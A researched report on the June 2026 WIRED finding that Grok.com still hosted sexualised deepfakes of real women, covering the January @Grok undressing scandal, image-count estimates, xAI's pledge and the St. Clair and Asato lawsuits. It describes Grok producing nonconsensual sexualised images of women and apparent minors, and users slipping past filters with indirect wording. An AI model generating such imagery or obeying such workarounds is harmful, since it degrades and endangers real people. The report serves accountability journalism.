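# The June 2026 investigation into sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok

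## Grok's image tools, the January 2026 scandal and xAI's pledge

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Grok.com, the website of the AI chatbot Grok, was still hosting sexualised AI images and videos of famous women. Grok is made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. In January 2026, users had flooded Musk's social network X with pictures of women that Grok had digitally undressed. X responded with a public pledge, saying it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. Whether the June findings show a broken pledge depends heavily on what X promised in January, which was narrower than some headlines suggested at the time.

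A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person. Nonconsensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Nudification is the use of AI to remove or reduce the clothing in a photo of a real person. None of these terms covers a picture of an invented woman in underwear, which complicates every count of what Grok produced.

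### The companies and the three ways to reach Grok

X Corp. runs the social network and xAI develops the chatbot. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) investigated both companies under the country's private-sector privacy law and describes their corporate relationship in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*. They became sister companies under one holding company in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026. Musk owned both sides of the deal, as Tamsut (2026) noted in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. The January scandal came just before the SpaceX takeover, and WIRED's findings came after it.

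The company was still called xAI in January and June 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

People can reach Grok in three ways:

- @Grok is an account on X that xAI operates. A user mentions it in a thread and it replies in the same thread, much as another user would.
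- Grok on X is a chatbot that X Corp. provides inside the X platform, for anyone with an X account.
- Standalone Grok is the Grok app and the website Grok.com. xAI operates both, and they have some settings and features that the other two lack.

Anything @Grok makes in a public thread is public by default, but other people can see a creation from Grok on X or Standalone Grok only if its user shares a public link to it. Anyone with the link can open that one creation, and the link may spread further than the user expects. AI Forensics (2026), a European nonprofit, warned in *AI-generated Image Abuse* that the "share" features of chatbots can leave conversations indexed and open to others even when nobody has posted them on a social platform.

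### From image generator to "Edit Image" button

Grok had no image generator when xAI released it in November 2023. The first one arrived in August 2024, ran on another company's model and worked only in Grok on X. In December 2024 xAI introduced its own model, Aurora, and added it to Standalone Grok as well. From March 2025 the @Grok account could make images from text prompts, and about a month later it could also edit existing ones.

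In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine on all three routes. The Canadian report singles out Grok Imagine's improved ability to keep faces in edited pictures true to the original. This is useful in ordinary photo editing, but it also keeps women recognisable in nudified images.

Grok Imagine makes pictures and videos, and its "spicy mode" can generate adult content, as Chan (2026) explained in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. AI Forensics dates the mode to August 2025 and notes that it allowed full nudity on Grok.com. In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX includes "'Spicy' Imagine Mode" among features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

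On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button sent users to the standalone service Grok.com, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X, all within a few clicks.

### Undressing women in public threads

Most of the scandal, however, involved the @Grok account. A user would reply to a woman's photo and tag @Grok with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". The account would post the altered picture in the thread, where she and everyone else reading could see it.

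For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies to other posts, and 97.5 per cent of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image. About 30 per cent of the people requesting images had a profile picture that showed a face, and software classified 83 per cent of that group as male. Bouchaud presents the 83 per cent figure as a first approximation, but AI Forensics later repeated it without that qualification.

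Some of the targets were teenagers who had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Strangers then asked for sexualised versions in the replies, and @Grok complied in each case Bouchaud describes. Adult women protested publicly. One wrote "I didn't give you my permission" on 5 January under a sexualised image of herself.

xAI did have safeguards, meaning the filters, monitoring, access limits and rules that are supposed to stop a model from producing prohibited content. Among them were classifiers, programs that sort prompts or images into allowed and prohibited. The companies later told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round these protections with innocent-looking words such as "floss". Some users probably did. But Bouchaud found "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" among the most common words in the prompts, and nobody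 would choose those words to slip past a filter.

The reason a known abuse grew so sharply is less clear. The "Edit Image" button is one possible cause, but @Grok had already been able to edit pictures for about eight months when the button appeared, and AI Forensics describes requests to undress people as rising throughout December. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) point to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account had published 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before his post. From 31 December to 8 January, also nine days, it published more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. The timing suggests that Musk's post may have contributed, but the button was only a week old, and these totals cannot separate the effects of the two.

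X and xAI say that they began investigating on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two young girls in sexualised attire. A few days later another post from the account admitted "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Both posts came from a chatbot's account, so it is unclear how far they count as statements by the company.

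### How many images, and how anyone knows

Three groups tried to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced. All three worked from samples of the images that @Grok had posted on X and used AI models to sort them.

The New York Times analysed 525,000 Grok images from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, a second classified those images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts were sexualised images of women, and described this estimate as conservative. Applying that percentage to 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

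The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over 11 days starting on 29 December. It defined "sexualised" images as those showing photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The centre classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to its results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, that gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, an average of about 190 a minute. The peak rate must have been higher, since the surge began only on the third day.

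The centre's figure for children rests on far fewer cases. It found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in the sample, which it scaled up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture add further uncertainty.

AI Forensics studied an earlier week, from 25 December to 1 January, and did not estimate a total. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to describe 20,000 images from that week and checked 100 of them by hand. According to the model's descriptions, 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

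| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec to 8 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 Dec | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% | About 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

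The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes mostly from differences in what was counted. The two extra days in the centre's period explain very little of it, since 41 per cent of 4.6 million is still only 1.9 million. The centre's inclusion of men matters more. Bouchaud found that 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire were women, and if the same held for the centre's sample, leaving out the men would reduce its 65 per cent to about 53. This calculation is rough, because it uses a ratio from a different week and a different definition, but it suggests that men account for about half of the gap.

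The rest of the difference probably comes from the definition. The centre counts any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear, however ordinary the pose. The Times used a model to classify the images, and its article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which may well not flag an ordinary beach picture. The Times's lower figure is safer as a minimum, but readers who think that putting a stranger in a bikini is a sexual act whatever the pose will prefer the centre's.

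None of these numbers is a count of deepfakes. The centre did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell an altered photo of a real woman from a picture of someone who does not exist. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) pointed out that the centre's report gave no figure for images made without consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada nonetheless summarises the estimate as about 3 million "sexualized deepfakes", though the centre did not measure how many of the images were deepfakes. Bouchaud found that most people called on @Grok under someone else's post, so a great many of the images probably did alter real photos, but the number is unknown.

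Famous women were among the targets from the start. The centre identified Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez, Billie Eilish and Kamala Harris, among others, in the sexualised images it sampled. But famous women were probably a small minority of the targets. Public figures of any kind appeared in only 6 per cent of Bouchaud's images, and those who appeared most often were men such as Donald Trump, Musk and Cristiano Ronaldo.

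The estimates also cover only what @Grok posted on X. AI Forensics separately examined two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and was far more explicit than what @Grok typically posted. Its brief does not explain how it chose those conversations, so the proportion is weak evidence about Standalone Grok as a whole. The finding still shows that all three counts left out the most explicit material.

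### What X announced on 9 and 14 January

By mid-January, French prosecutors had widened an existing investigation of X, the British regulator Ofcom had opened its own, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. X initially said that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible. xAI answered press enquiries with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

X first restricted the tool on 9 January (8 January in some accounts), when it limited image generation and editing through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. The number of images dropped sharply, but subscribers could still make them. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and it accused X of monetising the restriction instead of removing the capability.

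The pledge itself came late on Wednesday 14 January, in a statement from X's safety team. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quotes its three main parts:

- X had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from permitting "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to all users, including paid subscribers.
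- X would "geoblock" (switch off by location) the ability to create images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where such images are illegal.
- Only paid subscribers could now create or edit images through the Grok account at all, which X described as an "extra layer of protection".

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the ban on altering photos of real people applied to Grok's X account everywhere, while the block on generating new images of real people applied only where the law forbade them. This fits the quoted wording better than other accounts, since even careful outlets conflated the two restrictions. The Associated Press (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported the editing ban as if it applied only where such edits were illegal.

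Grok's output on X did change. Conger and colleagues observed a week later that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Those dates suggest that most of the fall came before X announced the pledge, and that earlier steps caused much of it. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that the new block was easy to bypass.

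### What the pledge left open

The editing ban named "the Grok account", which is a separate service from Standalone Grok. According to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions did not extend to the app or the website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. That content need not involve real people, so this does not establish whether users could still sexualise photos of real women there. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that the chatbot had produced sexualised images privately on demand until the Wednesday of the pledge, and that this seemed to have stopped by Thursday, at least in some places. xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its blocks to Standalone Grok on 14 January, which went further than its public pledge. On 20 January, AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate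 sexualised images of individuals.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, covered X but not Grok's website and apps, according to AI Forensics. The group warned that pressure on X could leave the same capabilities available on Grok.com.

The pledge did not cover invented people. A user could ask for a nude image of a woman who does not exist, and "spicy mode" was there to serve such requests. The pledge therefore depended heavily on the software's ability to tell a real person from an imaginary one. That is fairly easy when a user uploads a photo, and harder when a text prompt describes an actress without naming her.

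The statement also did not rule out, where the law allowed it, generating a new image of a real woman in underwear from a text prompt rather than by editing a photo of her. X did not list the places where it would block such images, so outsiders could not easily check whether it had done so. The editing ban referred to images and clothing but did not mention video or sexual poses in ordinary clothes.

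The technical measures dealt with making new images, but much of the June dispute concerns images that already existed. X did say it would remove posts containing nonconsensual nudity or child sexual abuse material, but that promise did not cover images stored on Grok.com. Even on X, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on 15 January, Engadget reported, and anyone with an image's direct web address could still open it after X had removed the post.

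## How WIRED found the images and what they showed

WIRED ran the June investigation, and most of what other outlets published about it is summary. IBTimes UK published a detailed account, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, on 12 June 2026, and technology sites in France, Brazil and Russia published theirs the same day or the next. All of them rely on WIRED for the facts, so their agreement adds little confirmation. They differ in places about what WIRED found, and some of the differences affect whether xAI appears to have kept its pledge.

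On 7 January, a week before the pledge, WIRED and AI Forensics reported that people were using Grok.com to make fully explicit pornography. WIRED's reporters returned to the site in June.

### Hundreds of public links

The reporters opened hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some of which had appeared on X only days earlier, according to IBTimes UK.

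A public link exists only if a user pressed "Share", and it may stay open for a long time. xAI (2025) explained in a consumer FAQ that the user can log in later and remove the link, but nothing in the FAQ suggests that the link expires by itself. The FAQ covers shared conversations and dates from two months before Grok Imagine came out, so the details for images may differ.

WIRED could therefore see a creation only if its user had made a link, the link had spread to somewhere the reporters looked, and the page was still up. Neither IBTimes UK nor Antipov's (2026) summary on the Russian site SecurityLab, *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, explains how WIRED found the links. This omission matters because reporters who search X for any link to Grok.com will collect a very different set from reporters who start on a deepfake forum.

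WIRED had few better options. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked xAI for a breakdown of the harmful or non-consensual deepfakes people had made with Standalone Grok, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one. Outsiders also couldn't sample Grok.com as they could X, where @Grok replies in public and researchers drew samples of 20,000 images or more in January.

The 15,000 image links gathered in two hours date from 31 December 2025, the day the surge on X began, and are not part of the June investigation. Some summaries include them in the June findings, which makes a search through a few hundred links look like a large-scale count.

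### Real women and invented women

According to IBTimes UK, the material featuring celebrities and a politician included nudity, sexual acts and scenes in which a giant man holds a woman captive. The women included US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. The video depicting St. Clair was posted on X. Some of the material was animated or obviously artificial, and some was photorealistic. AI Forensics had already found deepfakes of political figures on Grok.com, in conversations it examined in January.

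WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. If the women do not exist, no one's consent was needed, and xAI openly permits a good deal of adult content. IBTimes UK quotes Musk as saying that Grok is "supposed [to] allow upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films. Videos of sexual acts go well beyond that, although xAI's terms of service warn users that Grok may produce "sexual situations". The videos may be evidence that Grok's limits on pornography were loose, but they do not show that xAI failed to protect real women.

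It is unclear how many of the dozens of items showed real women. Social Media Today, a trade news site, quotes WIRED as saying that dozens of links led to "sexualized AI images and videos, including those created without the subject's consent". The word "including" allows for other items, such as those showing the invented women. IBTimes UK and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) both describe all of the dozens as non-consensual. Salvatico (2026), in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, goes further and describes dozens of items with explicit simulated nudity of celebrities and the congresswoman. This is hard to reconcile with IBTimes UK's report that the women in the captivity videos were partially clothed.

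WIRED's own wording, the safest guide here, supports the claim that Grok.com was hosting sexualised depictions of several real women, but not "dozens of nude deepfakes of celebrities". IBTimes UK was also imprecise about the January figures, describing the three million images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate as "explicit", though the centre's count included people in swimwear.

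The word "deepfake" fits the animated items poorly, because a cartoon of an actress is unlikely to deceive anyone. Antipov stresses the photorealistic images because a viewer may believe that the woman took part in a real scene. The Canadian commissioner, however, treats an AI image of an identifiable person as that person's personal information, whether or not what it depicts is real. On that view, a recognisable cartoon could also count as personal information.

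The captivity videos are harder to classify than plain nudity. A filter for nudity or for requests to remove clothing could easily let through a video of a partially clothed woman in a giant's fist. The January pledge does not obviously cover such a video either. AI Forensics argued in January that laws focused on "sexually explicit" images miss other sexualised or humiliating uses of a person's likeness, and these videos seem to be an example.

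AI Forensics also reported in January that Grok Imagine had produced images of suspected minors, and the organisation passed these images to the French authorities. The accounts by IBTimes UK and Antipov do not mention such material among the June findings.

### Indirect wording

IBTimes UK reports that users who wanted graphic material often described it indirectly rather than in explicit terms. Clubic adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly.

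In the first week of the scandal, at the start of the year, plain requests to @Grok had been enough. If people later needed roundabout wording, xAI's filters were probably blocking at least some plain requests by then. The comparison is inexact because the earlier requests went to @Grok on X, while WIRED was looking at Grok.com, where the filters may have been different all along.

Social Media Today doubts that any company can close this gap completely, because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. That is probably true, but it is a weaker defence of Grok if other companies' chatbots refuse the same wording.

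### The same prompts in four other chatbots

WIRED gave four other chatbots the kind of prompts that had worked in Grok Imagine. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused them as inappropriate. Google's Gemini refused one request but answered another with a picture of a celebrity held in a giant's fist. Google would not comment on the result.

The test is too small to rank the chatbots. IBTimes UK does not give the number of prompts, but there were at least two, because Gemini complied once and refused once. If there were exactly two, a chatbot that accepted half of all such requests would still refuse both a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), assuming its answers were independent. Two refusals are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT, Meta AI or Claude reliably refuses such requests. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently on different attempts, so Gemini's two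 results might have been reversed on another day.

The choice of prompts also biased the comparison against Grok. Antipov describes them as requests that Grok Imagine had already allowed, so Grok's failure on them was known before the comparison. A fairer test would include requests that Grok refuses, to see whether ChatGPT or Gemini allows any of them.

Neither summary mentions WIRED giving the prompts to Grok again in June. If WIRED did not, the test may have compared an older version of Grok, with weaker filters, against the June versions of its rivals.

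Three other companies' products refused, which shows that at least some of these requests could be blocked and makes it harder to argue that the wording was too subtle for any filter. Gemini also produced an image, but IBTimes UK does not describe it as nude or sexual, so it may have been much milder than the videos on Grok.com.

Part of the gap probably comes from policy. IBTimes UK contrasts xAI with Google and OpenAI, which distance their systems from explicit material. xAI allows sexual content about invented adults, so Grok has to work out whether the woman in a request is real. A chatbot that refuses sexual requests in general doesn't have to do this. Antipov points out that a policy like xAI's demands especially precise filters. These are technically difficult to build, but xAI chose the policy that requires them.

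WIRED's test does not stand entirely alone, since Reuters had also compared Grok with other chatbots earlier in the year.

### Why "dozens of hundreds" is not a rate

"Dozens" and "hundreds" are too imprecise to establish what share of the links led to sexualised pages, let alone what share of Grok Imagine's output is sexual. Two dozen sexualised pages among 900 links would be under 3 per cent, while 90 among 200 would be 45 per cent.

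Exact figures would not help much in estimating the overall scale, because WIRED's links were not a random sample and the total was unknown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could scale up its January result because it had a random sample and a known total. For a sense of scale, xAI told the Canadian commissioner that in February 2026 it had about 1.3 million daily users in Canada alone, counting only those it calls "monetizable".

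The reporters' sample of links is probably biased in both directions. They were investigating sexual deepfakes and presumably looked where they expected to find them, which would raise the share of sexual material. But people who make sexual images of a real woman may keep them private, and xAI may already have deleted some of the worst pages, both of which would lower the share. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

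IBTimes UK and Antipov both suggest that the links reveal only part of what users were making. Users certainly made more than WIRED found, since it could not see anything they had kept to themselves. Whether the unseen creations were as sexual as the ones it found is unknown.

The finding is more useful as a minimum, which does not require sampling. In June, at least dozens of sexualised pages were open to anyone who had the links, and some depicted real women who had not consented.

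### Hosting in June, creation at an unknown date

Several outlets took the fact that Grok.com was hosting the material to mean that Grok was still making it. Social Media Today reports that "Grok is still generating deepfake nudes based on user prompts", and cites WIRED's sentence about links hosted on Grok.com as support. Salvatico does the same in his headline. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was more careful, telling reporters that explicit content was apparently "still being hosted on Grok and shared on X".

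The distinction matters because the January measures were aimed at new images. A video from November 2025 that was still online in June would be a failure to remove old material, but it would not be evidence of whether the new filters worked.

WIRED could not date the creations from their pages because the platform hides the timestamps. Grok Imagine came out in July 2025, so a video on Grok.com in June 2026 could have been up to eleven months old. More than half of those eleven months came before the pledge.

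The posts on X are better evidence, because X shows when a user posted something. Some of the material appeared there in the days before WIRED published. Users may have made it earlier than they shared it, but people tend to share things soon after making them, and it would be odd if every recent post led to something from before mid-January. The roundabout prompts are also weak evidence that some of the material was recent, if users adopted them in response to the new filters. Grok probably made some of this material after the pledge, but it is uncertain how much, and whether that includes the videos of famous women.

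A similar problem had come up within a week of the pledge. The Euronews article *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) cited 2,000 Grok conversations analysed by AI Forensics as evidence that people were still making explicit images with Grok. But AI Forensics did the analysis on 19 January, and some of the conversations may have taken place earlier. The researchers also told Euronews that users could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine instead of Grok on X. WIRED's June material came from the same website.

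On 20 January, Euronews also tested Grok directly by asking for a sexual image. Grok refused and said xAI had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Direct tests are a better way to find out what a generator will make, because the tester knows the date and the exact request. But one refusal is very little evidence, and Grok's description of its own safeguards adds hardly any, because a chatbot can repeat news reports about itself without having any information about how its filters perform.

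Hosting the images is a serious failure in itself. AI Forensics says a social platform mostly removes existing material after someone flags it, while a company that runs an image generator also has to prevent harmful output. The open pages on Grok.com are direct evidence of how xAI handled removal. xAI had written in 2025 that it might use automated classifiers and other tools to check whether users were following its policies, so it did not have to depend entirely on complaints. The pages and posts disappeared after WIRED asked xAI and X about them.

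The recent posts on X also harm the women, even if the videos were old. Antipov reports that lawyers and specialists in digital abuse are especially worried by the combination of an image generator and a social network. Making and spreading such material used to require separate tools and websites, and at least some skill. With Grok Imagine and X, which belong to the same group of companies, a user can make a video and publish it almost immediately. AI Forensics put X's audience at more than 500 million users.

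### Had the safeguards improved?

Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had added since January appeared to have reduced one kind of abuse, the undressing of real people. Fewer such images were appearing on X, and users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation.

The complaints are fairly persuasive, because people who want to make this material have no reason to make xAI look good. The decline on X is weaker evidence about Grok.com, because users can make images there without posting them. IBTimes UK does not name these researchers or give figures for the decline.

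Social Media Today suggests that xAI had only restricted access to the image tools instead of improving their guardrails. Limiting the tools to paying subscribers must have accounted for some of the drop on X, but people who could still use them were complaining about moderation, so the filters had probably become stricter as well.

Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert who has tracked explicit synthetic material for nearly a decade, accepted that Grok and X might have made some changes after the January backlash, but thought they had not brought Grok "up to the standard of the other mainstream tools". This is compatible with what the other researchers said, because they were comparing Grok with its own record in January, while Ajder was comparing it with its competitors. WIRED's handful of prompts offers only slight support for his view, and Gemini's lapse suggests that the standard among those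 competitors is uneven. His long experience is probably better evidence than the test.

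## The women depicted and their legal options

The only women named in coverage of WIRED's findings are Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, and Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator. Guessing who the other celebrities were would only send more people looking for the videos.

Going by IBTimes UK's account, the material featuring Ocasio-Cortez appears to have been among the captivity videos of partly clothed women. The video of St. Clair showed her dancing in a bikini. Ocasio-Cortez's spokespeople did not immediately respond to WIRED, and IBTimes UK quotes nothing from St. Clair about the June video. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said the material included images "ridiculing the mother of Musk's child".

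Neither description mentions full nudity or a sexual act. This weakens the two women's legal options, at least in the United States, where federal law on intimate images depends heavily on which parts of the body are visible.

### St. Clair's case against xAI

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced its pledge. She says she began reporting deepfakes of herself to X in 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. X first replied that the images did not break its rules. She says it later promised not to allow images of her to be used or altered without her consent, but the images kept coming. In what she calls retaliation, X also took away her premium subscription, verification mark and ability to earn money from an account with a million followers.

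It is not entirely clear who made the promise. Newsday attributes it to the platform, but Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, an article in a law school's entertainment law review, attributes it to Grok. A written assurance from X's staff would be a commitment by the company. A chatbot's promise to stop is much weaker evidence of one, because chatbots often agree to things that nobody has arranged for them to do.

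The suit alleges that users had Grok alter a photo of St. Clair at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. Other images showed her as an adult in sexualised positions, and one put St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas. On the day of the pledge, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. His statement covered only naked images, so it does not contradict her allegation about the bikini photo.

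Her lawyers treat Grok as a defective product. The claims include defective design, a manufacturing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The lawyers probably chose product law largely because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Section 230 would very likely protect X if a user had made the bikini picture in Photoshop and posted it there, but Grok made this picture.

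Opinions differ on how much that matters. Baldocchi writes that platforms offering generative AI have received Section 230 protection, and that courts usually limit claims over deepfakes to the individual offenders. Ahmed, who is not a lawyer, told Fortune that AI platforms lack the protection social media companies have. The statute gives his view some support, because it does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. xAI can answer that the user supplied both the photo and the idea. The case would be a good test of this question if a court reached it.

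Under the New York test that Baldocchi sets out, St. Clair would have to show that Grok's design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its risks. xAI made its January pledge and restricted the tool within weeks of the scandal, but American evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove a defect. They may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

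xAI's first response was about where the case should be heard. On the day St. Clair sued, the company moved her case from the state court to the federal court in Manhattan. It also sued her in Texas, arguing that she had accepted terms of service that require users to bring disputes there. St. Clair called the countersuit "ridiculous" in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking*. Her argument is that the terms cover her own use of X, while her suit concerns pictures other people made of her. That is a reasonable distinction, but she did have an X account, and some of the source photos came from it.

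The choice of court may affect the result. The Texas suit is before Judge Reed O'Connor, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. Nolan reports that O'Connor has handled several cases involving X and has owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called X's choice of district "a form of judge shopping". X has not explained the choice. A transfer could also change which state's law applies to St Clair's claims.

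St. Clair has mostly lost the argument over venue so far. In January, the New York court refused her request for an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why the court should not grant one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). It also asked why the case should not go to Texas. In April, she asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying" (Curley, *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*, 2026).

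By July the New York court had decided to send her case to Texas, and she had petitioned a federal appeals court to stop the move. A judge declined to pause the transfer because she had not shown that the petition was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). Seven months after she sued, the two sides were still arguing about which court should hear the dispute. The Texas clause does not always lead to a transfer. In September a California judge refused to transfer a proposed class action over Grok deepfakes.

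Her suit adds some evidence on the pledge. In late January she told Nolan that people could still make such images of her with the Grok app and website. Her word alone should not carry too much weight because she is suing the company, but AI Forensics had reported the same workaround a week earlier. The June video is also harder for X to excuse than a video of a celebrity who had never complained, because she had already made reports to X and sued xAI. The video showed her in a bikini and was still on X, although its date of creation is unknown.

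### Asato's claim in London

Users made fake images of Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, in January, though accounts of WIRED's findings do not mention her. In its response to her claim, xAI has addressed in detail whether a woman has any rights over a fake picture of herself, which it has not yet done in St. Clair's case.

Asato publicly condemned Grok on 6 January. Users began asking it for sexualised images of her around 11 January, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*. X had restricted the @Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers two days earlier, so these users either subscribed or reached Grok another way. The results included pictures of her in a bikini and a video, made from a television interview, that showed men drugging and assaulting her.

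Labour MP Jess Asato announced her claim against xAI on 3 June, nine days before IBTimes UK published its account of WIRED's investigation. The claim has two main grounds. The Jerusalem Post's *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images* reported that her law firm, AWO, describes it as an early test of whether a developer is liable for how it designed an AI system.

The first option is a claim for misuse of private information, a civil wrong in English law. A claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the court then weighs her privacy against other people's freedom of expression.

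The second is data protection. JURIST lists five articles of the UK General Data Protection Regulation in her claim, covering the basic principles for handling personal data, the need for a lawful basis, special protection for sensitive data such as information about a person's sex life, the right to object, and the duty to build data protection into a system's design. The last fits her case best because most of her complaint is about how xAI built Grok.

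Her lawyers rely heavily on Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before users make requests. They allege that under these instructions, Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and was to "assume good intent". They also say the assault video contained details that no user had asked for, such as the pulling up of her clothing. If they are right, this is one of the most important facts in the case, because xAI cannot easily blame users for details they did not request.

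Asato wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. In July she also asked for a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court order a company to take specific steps to comply with data protection law. The order would require xAI to erase all its copies of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making images of her or training on her data.

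This order would be hard to carry out. A filter on her name would not stop someone who uploads a photo without naming her or who describes her indirectly, much as users in WIRED's investigation often worded their requests indirectly. A face-matching system would work better, but xAI would have to keep a record of her face, which is sensitive personal data. Blocking sexual edits of every real person would avoid this problem and also protect women who cannot afford to sue. In January, X claimed to be doing something close to this, at least for edits by the @Grok account that show real people in revealing clothing.

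xAI, by then renamed SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the assault video, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It left others available. Its argument about those is that sensible viewers would recognise them as AI-generated, "fictitious and implausible", and that Asato therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also denies that she is entitled to the order.

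English judges have said that information can be private even when it is false, notably in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), a case about a book on the singer Loreena McKennitt. The argument that a picture known to be fake does not invade privacy still has some basis, because the viewer learns nothing true about Asato's body or private life. However, it would give the least protection against the most extreme fantasies, because they are the least believable. Many women would also say that the humiliation does not depend on whether anyone believes the picture.

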